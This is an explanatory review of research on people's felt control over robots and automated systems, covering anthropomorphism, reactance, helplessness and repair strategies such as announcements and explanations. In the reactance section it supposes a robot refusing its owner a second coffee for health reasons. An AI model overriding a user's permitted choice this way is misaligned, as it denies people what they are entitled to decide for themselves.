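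In three other studies, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that worked unpredictably than to ones that worked predictably. Brain regions associated with thinking about other minds were also more active when people evaluated the unpredictable machines. But some participants judged only descriptions of gadgets, according to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, so they could not have lost control of the gadgets.

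Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011) compared people who expected to interact with a predictable robot, people who expected to interact with an unpredictable one, and people who expected no interaction. Those who expected to meet the unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more and accepted it more readily, so unpredictability may not mainly make people hostile. However, they had not yet given the robot an order or seen it ignore one, and people may enjoy waiting to meet an unpredictable robot more than living with it.

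Unpredictable animals, like unpredictable machines, can seem more human. Waytz describes an experiment in which people watched a video of two dogs and attributed more human qualities to the less predictable one. Participants with a strong general desire for control attributed more human qualities to both dogs than other participants did. Since everyone watched the same dogs, this suggests that a person's motives matter as well as the animal's behaviour, although people who desire control may also have other traits that encourage anthropomorphism.

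### Wanting to predict, or just noticing something lifelike?

People might see a mind in an unpredictable machine even if they have no wish to predict it. Most things that move unpredictably, such as dogs and other people, have minds, so people may simply take unpredictability as a sign of one. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes a similar route: unpredictable behaviour makes a robot seem autonomous, which makes other human characteristics seem plausible. An erratic robot should seem more human whether people are following this route or trying to predict the robot, so comparing it with a steady one cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

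Another of the 2010 studies gives the best evidence that wanting to predict a robot is part of why people anthropomorphise it. Participants watched videos of a robot, and a randomly chosen group received money for predicting what it would do. The paid group anthropomorphised the robot more. The money gave them a reason to want to predict the robot without making it any more erratic. But it may also have made them watch more closely and notice more lifelike details. An experimenter could check this by paying a third group to count the robot's arm movements, which requires attention but no prediction.

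If people attribute minds to machines in order to understand them, doing so should make them feel that they understand the machines better. Waytz and colleagues tested this with short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. Each participant described two films in human terms and the other two objectively. Participants then felt that they understood and could predict the things they had described in human terms better than the others. Waytz calls this perceived mastery, but it is not quite a sense of control, because it concerns prediction rather than influence. Writing an explanation of the behaviour could also have made participants feel that they understood it.

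Anthropomorphism and unpredictability may therefore affect each other, as *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* points out. An unpredictable robot should seem more human, but seeming more human should then make it feel less unpredictable. If a survey measures both at the same moment, the two effects will partly cancel out, and the correlation may be close to zero even if both effects are strong.

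### Unpredictable or uncontrollable?

Most of these studies varied how well people could predict something, not how much they could influence it. The two often go together, but a person can have one without the other, as these four invented robots illustrate.

| | The owner can foresee what happens | The owner can't foresee what happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Orders make a difference** | Brings whatever the owner orders, at once | Brings whatever the owner orders, after anything from a minute to an hour |
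| **Orders make no difference** | Brings a bowl at noon every day | Brings random objects at random times |

If people see minds in robots mainly to predict what they will do, both robots on the right should seem more human than those on the left. If they do it to make up for a lack of control, both robots in the bottom row should seem more human, including the one that always brings a bowl at noon. Dayle David asks in the title of a 2022 thesis on social robots, listed in Ouvrir la science's *Thesis open science prizes*, whether anthropomorphism is a "compensatory strategy" for a lack of control. The noon robot would test this idea well, because its owner lacks control but already knows what will happen.

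One experiment that Waytz describes did vary control. Barrett and Johnson (2003) had people describe marbles that an electromagnet was moving. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely wrote as if the marbles had intentions, while those who did not control it were significantly more likely to do so. But participants who controlled the magnet could also predict how the marbles would move and knew what was moving them. In terms of Wegner and Wheatley's theory, they were themselves an obvious cause of the movement, so they needed no other explanation. To isolate the effect of control, the experimenter could announce every movement in advance to participants who did not control the magnet.

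People don't always see a robot as more human when it acts on its own. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell and colleagues (2019) told 99 students either that a robot was fully autonomous or that someone in another room was controlling it. The students then watched a video of the robot talking with a student about its abilities and college football. On one checklist of adjectives, they attributed more human social qualities to the remote-controlled robot, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Crowell and colleagues suggest that the students were describing the hidden person. The robot also followed a script and conversed smoothly, so its behavior needed little explanation and may have prompted little effectance motivation.

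Phillips and de Visser expect people to read more into a robot when it is new to them and less as they come to understand how it works. If they are right, experiments with first encounters may overstate how much of a mind owners see in a household robot they have used for a year.

### When a robot seems not to try

People who see a mind in a machine can also blame the machine. The social psychologist Bernard Weiner argued that people judge a failure by whether the person could have prevented it. They sympathize with a student who works hard and still fails a test, because they think of ability as something one can't control, but they blame a student who fails after a week of parties, because effort is controllable.

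Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) tested whether this applies to robots in *When robots appear to have a mind*. They showed people seven videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at tasks. In one video, NAO had to put a toy giraffe in a box. One group saw the giraffe slip from NAO's hands on the way, which looked like a lack of ability. The other group saw NAO grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, which looked like a lack of effort. After each video, participants rated the robot and their own reactions from 1 to 5. The table shows average ratings from the 63 people in the analysis.

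| | Seemed unable | Seemed not to try | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of the robot | 2.12 | 2.80 | Yes |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 | Yes |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 | Yes |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 | No |
| Wish to put the robot away | 1.81 | 1.94 | No |
| Willingness to help it | 3.12 | 3.03 | No |
| Willingness to let it try again | 3.63 | 3.60 | No |

Agency here means the robot's apparent control over its own behaviour, not the viewer's sense of agency. Participants who saw a robot that seemed not to try attributed more agency to it and blamed it more, much as Weiner's theory predicts for people, but they were not significantly angrier or less willing to help. Even the higher blame rating was close to the bottom of the scale. After a strict correction for testing ten reactions, the difference in disappointment (p = 0.003) would remain significant, but the difference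 in blame (p = 0.019) would not.

Participants also rated the robot that threw a giraffe across the room as less predictable than the one that dropped it. When van der Woerdt and Haselager took predictability into account, the effect on agency shrank and the effects on blame and disappointment disappeared, so surprise may explain much of the result. But they measured everything at the same time, so they can't tell whether surprise made the robot seem to have a mind or the appearance of a mind made the failure more surprising.

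Participants who found the disobedient robot less predictable tended to be angrier (the correlation between predictability and anger was −0.53), which suggests that surprise and anger are related. How much agency they attributed to the robot was less closely related to their anger (0.36) and almost unrelated to their wish to put it away (0.04).

Viewers of these videos had nothing at stake. Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe an experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which a robot misjudged people's performance in a game and so kept them from winning a $20 prize. 65% of participants held the robot morally accountable to some extent. But people who lose something may have another reason to blame a machine. In other studies, people blamed a computer when they lost a game and took the credit when they won, which van der Woerdt and Haselager attribute to self-serving bias rather than to seeing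 a mind in the computer. The same bias may also explain the results of a set of money games that Waytz describes, in which people who did badly were more likely to think they were playing against an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer.

### Looking for order elsewhere

According to the idea of compensatory control, people who lack control over one thing try to find order somewhere else, even in something unrelated. A traveller stranded by a cancelled flight might become more open to conspiracy theories, or more convinced that everything happens for a reason. Waytz cites experiments by Kay and colleagues in which a loss of control strengthened people's belief in a god with plans and intentions.

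The best-known evidence comes from six experiments in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008). Whitson and Galinsky reduced some participants' control by giving them random feedback on a task or having them write about a time when they had lacked control. These participants were more likely to see objects in images of fuzzy dots, find false correlations in stock market information, suspect conspiracies and develop superstitions. The effect was weaker when participants had affirmed their sense of self. Whitson and Galinsky also measured people's need for structure directly. They concluded that all these illusions had the same underlying motive.

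Ten years later, van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, reported seven experiments that found no such effect. Three measured magical thinking, two measured agent detection (the tendency to see signs of a living or intentional being), one measured conspiracy beliefs and one measured paranormal beliefs. Their Bayesian analyses supported the hypothesis of no effect, which is more informative than a statistically nonsignificant result. They also redid a recent meta-analysis of experiments that manipulated people's sense of control, and found a fairly small average effect and strong evidence of publication bias, which makes the published average too high because successful experiments are more likely to be published.

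### What a null result means if people still felt in control

Experiments like these involve two links. The manipulation has to lower felt control, and lower felt control has to make people see patterns. If the manipulation works only through felt control, its effect on pattern perception is the product of the two:

total effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the manipulation lowers people's sense of control, and *b* is how much pattern perception rises for each unit of that sense lost, with all variables measured in standard deviations. In a hypothetical case where *b* is 0.3, a strong manipulation with an *a* of 1 would have a total effect of 0.3, and an experimenter would need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A weak manipulation with an *a* of 0.1 would have a total effect of 0.03 and require about 17,400 people per group for the same chance.

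A null result therefore shows that *a* × *b* is close to zero, but not which of the two is small. Bayesian support for the null hypothesis doesn't solve this, because it also concerns the total effect. The experimenter needs a manipulation check on how much control people feel at the time.

| | People see more patterns | People do not see more patterns |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt control clearly fell** | Supports compensatory control, if mood and other side effects can't explain it | Counts against compensatory control |
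| **Felt control barely changed** | Something else caused the effect, or it arose by chance | Says little about compensatory control |

Van Elk and Lodder conclude that their results cast doubt on whether recalling a past event can change people's feelings of control. If it can't, their experiments belong mostly in the bottom right of the table. The results of Bukowski and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the kind of event people recall, and a check with questions only about the event itself would miss the difference.

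Some of Whitson and Galinsky's participants did a similar recall task, so a problem with the task would weaken the original findings too. If recalling a helpless moment doesn't change how much control people feel they have, something else must explain the extra patterns those participants saw, such as a worse mood or chance. This objection applies less to the experiments with random feedback, because they took away actual control, though such feedback can also make people feel that they are failing.

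The results on agent detection are the most relevant to robots, because seeing a mind in a machine is a similar judgement. They count against the idea that people who feel powerless in general will see agents everywhere, but much less against effectance motivation as an explanation of how people see a disobedient robot. Someone who has just written about a cancelled flight has no special need to predict a pattern on a screen, whereas someone whose robot has brought three bowls in a row has good reason to want to predict what it will do next.

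### Resisting the robot

Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the motivation to regain a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. In theory, it makes the forbidden option more attractive and turns people against whoever forbade it. If a robot refuses to bring its owner a second coffee for health reasons, the owner may want the coffee more, fetch it themselves and like the robot less.

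Research on robots has found only hints of this. Viewers in the Vienna experiment rated a robot somewhat less favourably when it gave a worker orders, and some people who met the robot Sunflower felt infantilised when it chose their medical appointment. Neither study measured whether people wanted a thing more because the robot had withheld it.

A direct test of reactance could use two drinks that each participant likes equally. The robot would refuse to serve one of them to the first group, tell the second group that it had run out, and let the third group have either. Everyone would rate both drinks before and after. Scarcity alone might make a drink more attractive, so reactance would be indicated if the drink's rating rose more when the robot refused to serve it than when the robot said it had run out.

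### Giving up

Learned helplessness is passivity that carries over from a situation beyond one's control to one where action would work. Seligman and Maier's experiment on yoked pairs of dogs, in which only one dog in each pair could control the shocks, is the classic demonstration. Many of the dogs that had lacked control later did not try to escape shocks even when they could, while their partners usually escaped.

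Someone who stops giving a robot orders is not necessarily helpless. Some participants in Mubin and Bartneck's experiment stopped using a turn command that never worked, but still steered the robot with the other turn command. Similarly, an owner who gives up on having a robot bring a cup can still get one from the kitchen.

Helplessness can keep an owner from noticing that the robot has improved. Suppose the robot ignores every order for a month, so that ΔP is zero, and a software update then raises ΔP to 0.8. An owner who still gives orders will notice within a day or so, but one who has stopped will not, because estimating ΔP requires seeing what happens after an order. That owner will go on believing that orders are useless, which was true until the update.

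Wortman and Brehm proposed in 1975 that reactance and helplessness are stages of one process, in which people who expect to have control resist when they first lose it and give up only after repeated failures. If so, the robot's owner should give more orders after the first few bowls and fewer after several weeks of them. The robot's logs could show this pattern, but the owner might also give fewer orders because they had sensibly learned to ignore a useless machine. To tell the difference, an experimenter could replace the robot with an obviously different one that obeys, and see whether the owner starts giving orders again.

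## What restores the feeling of control?

An owner who keeps giving orders after a run of bowls may come to feel in control again. Designers can try to help at three points: before the system acts, while it acts and after it has gone wrong. Many experiments on such remedies compare people who had the remedy with people who did not, which can show that it raises felt control. To show that it *restores* felt control, an experimenter also has to know how much people felt before they lost any:

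share restored = (rating after the remedy − rating after the loss) / (rating before the loss − rating after the loss)

Suppose an owner's rating of control falls from 6 to 3 when the robot starts bringing bowls, then rises to 4.5 once it announces what it will bring. The announcements have restored half of the loss. Without the original rating of 6, a reader could not tell whether they had restored all of it or only a little.

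### Announcing the next action

Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, had people supervise an automated system in an aircraft task while messages told them what the system was about to do. In two experiments, the messages made people more willing to accept what the system did and improved their performance. Pagliari and colleagues report that the messages also increased the supervisors' sense of control.

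The messages probably work by telling supervisors what to expect. Without a message, a person who has issued no command has no expectation to compare with what happens. After reading that the aircraft is about to turn left, they expect a left turn and then see one. The message also makes them think of the turn shortly before it happens, which meets Wegner and Wheatley's conditions of priority and consistency.

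Neither mechanism requires the supervisor to have any influence. If a robot announces "bowl" and brings a bowl whatever its owner replies, the announcement doesn't change ΔP. An announcement increases actual control only if the owner has time to object and the robot responds to the objection.

Supervisors felt more in control with messages than without them. But the loss of felt control that the messages are meant to repair was measured in other experiments, such as Berberian's flight task, so this result doesn't show how close the supervisors came to feeling as much control as someone flying by hand.

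### Showing how sure the system is

A system can also show users how likely it is to be right. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) tested this with an earlier version of the dot-avoidance task, which also mixed free choices with ones the computer imposed. When the computer displayed its confidence, participants had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better than when it did not. They also rated the system more favourably.

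The effect seems to have been modest. Vantrepotte and colleagues based the sample size for their later study of unreliable aids on this experiment's average effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

A confidence display helps people predict mistakes without making the system any more accurate. Take an invented aid that is right 75% of the time. Without a display, the best a user can do is to expect a 75% chance of success on every trial. If *p* is the true chance of success and the user knows it, the expected squared error of their forecast is

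*p* × (1 − *p*) = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

Suppose the aid shows 95% on half of the trials and 55% on the other half, and that these figures are accurate. It is still right 75% of the time, but the average squared error falls by about a fifth, to (0.0475 + 0.2475) / 2 = 0.1475. The user also knows which trials need attention. If the aid showed 95% on every trial, the display would make the user's forecasts worse than no display.

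Participants in the 2022 experiment also reported putting less effort into control when they could see the computer's confidence. This fits Pacherie's distinction between feeling in control and feeling that one has to exert control, since the first rose as the second fell. The experiment aimed to partly restore a sense of agency that automation had weakened, but in this task people felt *more* agency when the computer made the choice. The display therefore increased a sense of agency that automation had not weakened, rather than restoring a lost one.

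Making a choice easier may also protect people's sense of control when the result is unexpected. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment by Sidarus and colleagues in which hidden cues made a response easier or harder to select. People felt more control when the cue had matched their response, but only if the response had an unexpected effect. A confidence display that helps people choose might therefore support their sense of control most when the outcome is unexpected, though the experiment did not involve an automated aid.

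Berberian co-wrote the study of announcements, the review by Pagliari and colleagues, and the later study of unreliable aids, so results from researchers outside this group would be especially useful.

### Giving reasons

A system can announce what it will do and also explain why. Pagliari and colleagues propose that systems explain both their immediate and longer-term intentions. For example, an automated car might explain that it is braking for a cyclist and that it chose this road to avoid a traffic jam.

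*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, tested both kinds of explanation in simulated driving. Participants felt less in control when the AI assisted than when they controlled the car themselves. Explanations partly reversed this drop, especially when they covered both the immediate action and the wider goal. Because the experiment showed both a loss and a partial recovery, it is better evidence of restoration than the studies of messages and confidence displays.

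But participants lost the feeling of control because they had handed control over, not because the car failed. The explanations lost some of their effect when participants had said what they wanted and the car did something else. An owner who asks a robot for a cup and gets a bowl is in a similar position. An explanation may help the owner understand what the robot did, but they still don't have the cup.

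Explanations can also make people feel less free to decide. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made organisational decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Those who received detailed reasons rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, compared with 3.84 for those who received brief ones. The difference is small (0.19 standard deviations), and it reversed among students who scored high on openness to experience, a trait that includes intellectual curiosity. Perhaps a thorough argument for one option leaves the person with less to work out. Autonomy is different from felt control, so the result doesn't directly contradict the driving experiment.

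### Help that waits for the user

A system that steps in during an action can leave its user feeling that it has taken over. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by delaying the help until about when the user would have reacted anyway. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) describes two earlier studies that did this. In a tapping task by Kasahara and colleagues, help that arrived close to normal human reaction times made people faster without significantly reducing their sense of agency. In a simulated braking task, delayed help improved performance while agency ratings stayed close to those for unaided braking. In both studies, people may have mistaken the machine's action for their own.

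Davis and colleagues tested whether this also works when people can feel the machine move. The wearer of a body-powered prosthetic hand opens and closes it by moving the opposite shoulder, which pulls a cable. The cable carries force back to the shoulder, so the wearer can feel what the hand is doing. Twenty people without limb differences used the prosthesis's harness to control a gripper on a screen. The gripper held an object that began to fall at an unpredictable moment, and they had to stop it as quickly as possible.

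The robot's help was added to the participant's own movement:

gripper opening = starting opening − (*K* × shoulder movement) − help

*K* is a constant that converts shoulder movement into gripper movement. The help started at zero and, after a delay, grew to 8 mm over a fifth of a second. Davis and colleagues tested seven delays, from 0 to 600 ms after the object began to slip, and a condition without help. After 20 trials in each condition, participants rated four statements, such as "I was in control of the gripper" and "The gripper seemed to move on its own".

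Immediate help shortened the fall by an average of 25 cm but produced much lower agency scores than no help. Scores with help tended to rise with the delay and were highest at 400 and 500 ms. Participants' median reaction time without help was 380 ms, so many of them had already begun to respond before this help arrived, and some described it as "natural" or "synchronous". But help at 500 ms shortened the fall by only 2.5 cm, and help at 600 ms had no measurable benefit.

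Despite the paper's title, none of the delays fully preserved the sense of agency. Scores were significantly lower with help than with unaided control at every delay, but the loss was smaller when help came later. The experiment doesn't show which delay is best, because Davis and colleagues did not test the delays directly against one another.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from good timing. Later help leaves more of the task to the person, which could raise agency scores by itself. If timing has its own effect, scores should fall again when help comes too late. Among participants who received help after their usual reaction time, later help was associated with lower scores, but the correlation (−0.33) narrowly missed statistical significance.

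The participants' ratings may have reflected a real change in their control. The help was strong enough to stop the object even if they did nothing, so if the event is "the object stops", ΔP is about 1 without help and about 0 with it. Participants could still influence *when* the object stopped. When help was immediate, the robot largely determined this before they had time to react. When help came after 500 ms, a person who reacted at 380 ms acted before the robot and could still affect how far the object fell.

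Participants generally noticed the robot's help, so mistaking its movement for their own can't explain most of the recovery. Davis and colleagues suggest that people may instead have come to see the robot as a partner or as part of a tool. In their study, better performance did not raise participants' sense of agency, although it did in the experiment where a computer quietly ignored students' mistakes. They think this is because people who already have a clear feel for using a device without help don't need to judge their control by the results.

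### Letting people change the result

After a system makes a mistake, it can let the user adjust its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had earlier found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when using it would improve their results. In their 2018 experiments, people could rely on their own forecasts or on an imperfect algorithm's. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

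*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) interprets this as evidence that even minimal control can reduce people's aversion to flawed algorithms. It also cites Parra and Brusilovsky's study of a system that recommended publications. Users who could adjust how the system weighted different factors found the same recommendations more relevant, and often accepted one immediately after making an adjustment.

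These findings concern what people chose and how they judged the results. They suggest people value having some influence, but they don't show that a feeling of control fell after the algorithm's mistakes and returned when people could adjust it. People also don't always welcome more control. Honeycutt and colleagues cite several studies in which elaborate controls took more mental effort, so people used them less.

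### When correcting mistakes backfires

Honeycutt and colleagues tested in three experiments how giving feedback affects people's view of a system. In the first, people checked an AI system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. In the other two, a system sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and showed the five words that contributed most to its decision. Some people could replace these words with ones they considered more relevant.

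| | Faces in photographs | Textbook passages |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 107 | 144 and 94 |
| True accuracy | 80% throughout | 80% throughout |
| Perceived accuracy from first round to last | Fell | Rose |
| Effect of giving more detailed feedback | People thought the system had changed more for the worse | No significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust |

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest the difference comes from what people were correcting. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so fixing one draws attention to an obvious mistake, and spending time on the fix may make the mistake easier to remember. There is no single right list of five important words, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking.

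The evidence that correction backfires is weak. There was a barely significant effect on how much people thought the face detector had changed, and it accounted for less than 4% of the variation. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback also lowered trust, but their analysis of the first experiment found no significant effect on trust. The tasks also differed in more than one way, since only the text system explained its decisions.

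People may also react badly because they see no change after giving feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research by Stumpf and colleagues in which people who felt that a system had not used their feedback became more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any. Research on human teams also found that people lost trust when a leader asked for their views and then ignored them.

The first of the three experiments tested part of this explanation. Half of the participants were told that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and waited 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. The others were told that their answers would go to researchers. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the system never learned anything, and its accuracy stayed at 80%, so the experiment tested only the effect of being told about an update.

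An earlier study by the same group did vary accuracy, so some people used a system that improved. Giving detailed feedback still lowered their trust in it and their estimates of its accuracy. However, the improvement followed a script and did not depend on what each person had corrected. Correcting the system therefore made improvement no more likely (ΔP = 0), and users had little chance to see it apply their particular corrections.

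A yoked experiment could separate the effect of influencing a system from the effect of seeing it improve. Anna's system would stop making any kind of mistake she corrected. Ben's system would improve at the same rate, but in response to Anna's corrections. If Anna felt more in control than Ben, the reason would be her influence on the system, not just its improvement. The experimenter would have to ask them directly how in control they felt, which Honeycutt and colleagues did not do in any of their three experiments.

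### Finishing the job by hand

A user can also recover from a mistake without teaching the system anything. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025) describes a gripper worn on the forearm that closes when either its motor or the wearer's wrist moves. If the motor stops too soon, the wearer can extend their wrist to finish the grasp.

Nine people used a gripper and voice commands to move foam blocks from one set of small platforms to another, with nine blocks in each of nine rounds. The gripper worked properly in the first three rounds and the last three. In the middle three, it stopped too early on four of the nine grasps. A hidden researcher operated the gripper throughout.

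Participants rescued nearly all the failed grasps. They dropped no more than one block per round on average, and neither their reported workload nor the time they took increased significantly. Their trust in the robot still fell, but it returned to its earlier level in the last three rounds, even though they had been asked to rate it based on their whole experience since the start.

This clear fall and recovery was in trust, not felt control, and the two may have moved in different directions. Someone who saves a slipping block with their wrist could feel more in control of the block while trusting the robot less. Participants lost trust even though they could correct the errors, and regained it when the errors stopped. Everyone could use their wrist, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have recovered more slowly without this option.

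None of the participants moved their wrist while the motor was still closing the gripper, although they knew they could. They waited for the motor to stop and then took over if necessary. Some thought the robot had failed because of how they had spoken, and raised their voice or moved closer to the microphone. They seem to have believed that their speech still affected the grasp, although it had nothing to do with the failures.

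Correcting a machine with a movement may also feel different from correcting it with a command. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) distinguishes an instinctive sense of agency from a considered judgement, and reports that people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave to a computer. If this also applies to robots, an owner who says "no, the cup" and gets a cup may judge that they are in control but lack the instinctive feeling of control they get from using their own hand. An experimenter could test this by having users correct a gripper by voice or by wrist movement, with equal success and equal delays.

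### Recovering from one bowl

None of these experiments had people rate their feeling of control before a failure, after it, and after an attempt to repair the damage. Bayes' rule can suggest what such ratings might look like. In an earlier example, an experienced owner was 0.9 sure that their robot followed orders, and this fell to 0.47 when it brought a bowl instead of a cup. The robot would bring a cup with probability 0.95 if it followed orders and 0.5 if it did not. Each cup it brings after the bowl therefore multiplies the odds that the robot follows orders by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

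| After the bowl | Without an explanation | With a believable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No cups yet | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| One cup | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Two cups | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Three cups | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Four cups | 0.92 | 0.97 |

After the robot brings one bowl, it takes four cups to restore the owner's confidence to its earlier level if the robot gives no explanation. The right-hand column assumes that the robot explains that it misheard the order. After bringing a bowl, a robot that follows orders would give this explanation with probability 0.9, and one that goes its own way would give it with probability 0.3. The explanation therefore triples the odds that the robot follows orders, and two cups are enough instead of four. If both kinds of robot always gave this explanation, it would not restore any of the owner's confidence.

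An apology is likewise informative only if robots that will do better next time are more likely to apologise than robots that won't. Naming the order the robot should have followed may help more than a general apology, because it shows that the robot registered the order. Mubin and Bartneck's unpredictable robot both apologised for its errors and corrected them, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the apology from that of the correction.

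A study of apologies or explanations also has to account for how words can influence the ratings themselves. In *Susceptibility of agency judgments to social influence*, Baptista, Jacquet and colleagues (2022) had people play a short computer game and rate their control over the cursor from 1 to 7. A simulated player, presented as real, then gave an opinion on how much control the participant had. On two thirds of the trials, this opinion was one to three points higher or lower than the participant's own rating. When participants rated their control again, they tended to move towards the other player's opinion, even though the game was over and their actual control could no longer change.

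A robot that tells its owner "you were in control the whole time" might raise the owner's next rating of control in the same way. To detect this, an experimenter could randomly assign people whose robot has just mistakenly brought a bowl to four groups. The robot would apologise to the first group, explain the mistake to the second, let the third correct it and do nothing for the fourth. A fifth group would never receive a bowl. People would rate their control before the bowl, after it and after the attempted repair, with the fifth group giving ratings at the same times. Everyone would rate their control again after receiving several cups.

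If the apology affected only what people reported, ratings might rise at once and fall back before the last measurement. If it helped them see the robot as responsive, the gain should last, and they should be more willing to give it another order. Researchers could use the group that received no repair to measure how much of the recovery came from the cups alone. Recovery may take longer at home, where the robot might not bring another cup until the next day. Glawe and colleagues recommend moving research on agency and robots from short laboratory tasks to longer studies in real settings, where researchers could follow an owner from the first bowl through the following weeks.

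## Does feeling in control mean being in control?

When an owner's ratings of control recover, the owner may have regained real influence over the robot or may only feel that way. The ratings can't show which, because felt control can be high when actual control is low, and vice versa.

| | Has influence | Has no influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels in control** | Moves a dot on a screen by hand and recognises the movement | Presses the button at a pedestrian crossing that runs on a fixed timer |
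| **Feels little control** | Stops a moving object with a brake that responds half a second late | Watches a computer move the dot and can tell that it isn't following their hand |

The person at the crossing has an illusion of control, the feeling that they influence something they don't. The person with the slow brake makes the opposite mistake and underrates a control that works.

### Misled by coincidence

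Langer first proposed a theory of the illusion of control in 1975, according to *Understanding users negative emotions and continuous usage intention in short video platforms* (2024). Psychologists have widely treated the illusion as an egocentric bias, related to overconfidence and unrealistic optimism. In classic experiments, people overestimated their control over a light that flashed at random. Such optimism could be useful, because people who think nothing they do matters will miss rewards they could have had, while people who try too often may lose little.

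Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) argue in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* that people closely track the relation between their actions and events, and are misled into feeling in control when the two match by chance.

In one experiment, 48 people moved a hidden hand in a circle while they watched a dot on a screen for two seconds. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the other half it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants knew that both kinds were equally common. They said they controlled the dot on 88% of the trials where they did and on 36% of the trials where they didn't. Overall, they claimed control on 62% of trials but had it on 50%.

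Yon and colleagues then calculated how closely the dot's path had matched the hand's on each trial. Participants were more likely to claim control when the match was closer, even if it was a coincidence. A model based on participants' sensitivity to the match accounted for about 67% of the variation between people in the strength of the illusion. Adding a general tendency to claim control regardless of the evidence did not significantly improve the prediction.

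This shows that coincidence can produce some of the illusion of control, but perhaps not all of it. When Yon and colleagues simulated people's answers from their sensitivity alone, the simulated bias towards claiming control was less than a third as large as the real bias. Everyone also made similar circles, so a replayed movement often resembled the person's actual movement. A gambler's belief in a lucky number may have other causes.

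The same kind of coincidence could fool a robot's owner. Suppose a robot ignores all orders and brings a cup on half of all evenings at random. Its owner asks for a cup on four evenings and says nothing on four others. There is about a 14% chance that the robot will bring at least two more cups on the evenings with an order, which would make ordering seem to raise the chance of a cup by at least 50 percentage points. Observing more evenings makes this mistake less likely. With 40 evenings of each kind, the chance of such a large difference is less than one in 100,000.

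### A flash that stops nothing

Designers can also create the feeling of control deliberately. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) had people press a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. Participants knew that on many trials a computer would stop the circle regardless of when they pressed, and it did so on 86% of trials. On half of these automatic trials, the circle briefly flashed white when they pressed the key. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much they had stopped the circle themselves.

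| | Computer braked, no flash | Computer braked, flash | Participant braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 5.82 | 6.08 | 6.80 |
| Experiment 2 (24 other people) | 5.07 | 5.51 | 6.47 |

The flash closed between a quarter and a third of the gap in ratings between automatic and manual braking, although it had nothing to do with the brake. This effect depended on the flash coming from the circle and coinciding with the key press. Flashes at random moments lowered ratings from 5.91 to 5.54, and a white square that appeared above the circle at each press had no significant effect. Participants did control the flash, which may have made them feel that they controlled the stop as well.

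The flash seemed to raise felt control most where automation had lowered it most (a correlation of 0.43). But part of this correlation arises because the loss and the gain are both calculated from the same no-flash rating. If a person's rating is too low by chance, both will look larger.

In a third experiment, all 24 participants controlled the brake themselves and knew it. The flash did not affect their ratings of control, but delay did. Average ratings fell from about 6.4 with a 100 ms delay to about 4.1 with a 500 ms delay. People who stopped the circle with a slow brake therefore reported less control than people in the other experiments whose key press did nothing. The comparison is rough, because the groups differed and the group with the slow brake could compare it with faster ones.

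### Sliders that don't work

A placebo control is a button or setting that changes nothing but may make the user feel in control. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, tested settings for social media feeds and found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, users often blamed themselves, even when the control worked at random.

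A larger study, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random batch of posts at each setting, and others had no slider. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

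Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Only 28% of the people who had the slider used it, and because they chose to, the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. Hsu and colleagues think the small effect came from users' expectations. Another group had a button that only swapped the first two items in the feed, and clicking it did not make people noticeably more satisfied.

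The earlier placebo slider may have been more useful than it looked. The feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones. Users could therefore get rid of posts they didn't like, even though they couldn't choose popular ones. Whether a control is a placebo depends on which effect is being considered. ΔP was zero for making the posts more popular but close to 1 for making different posts appear.

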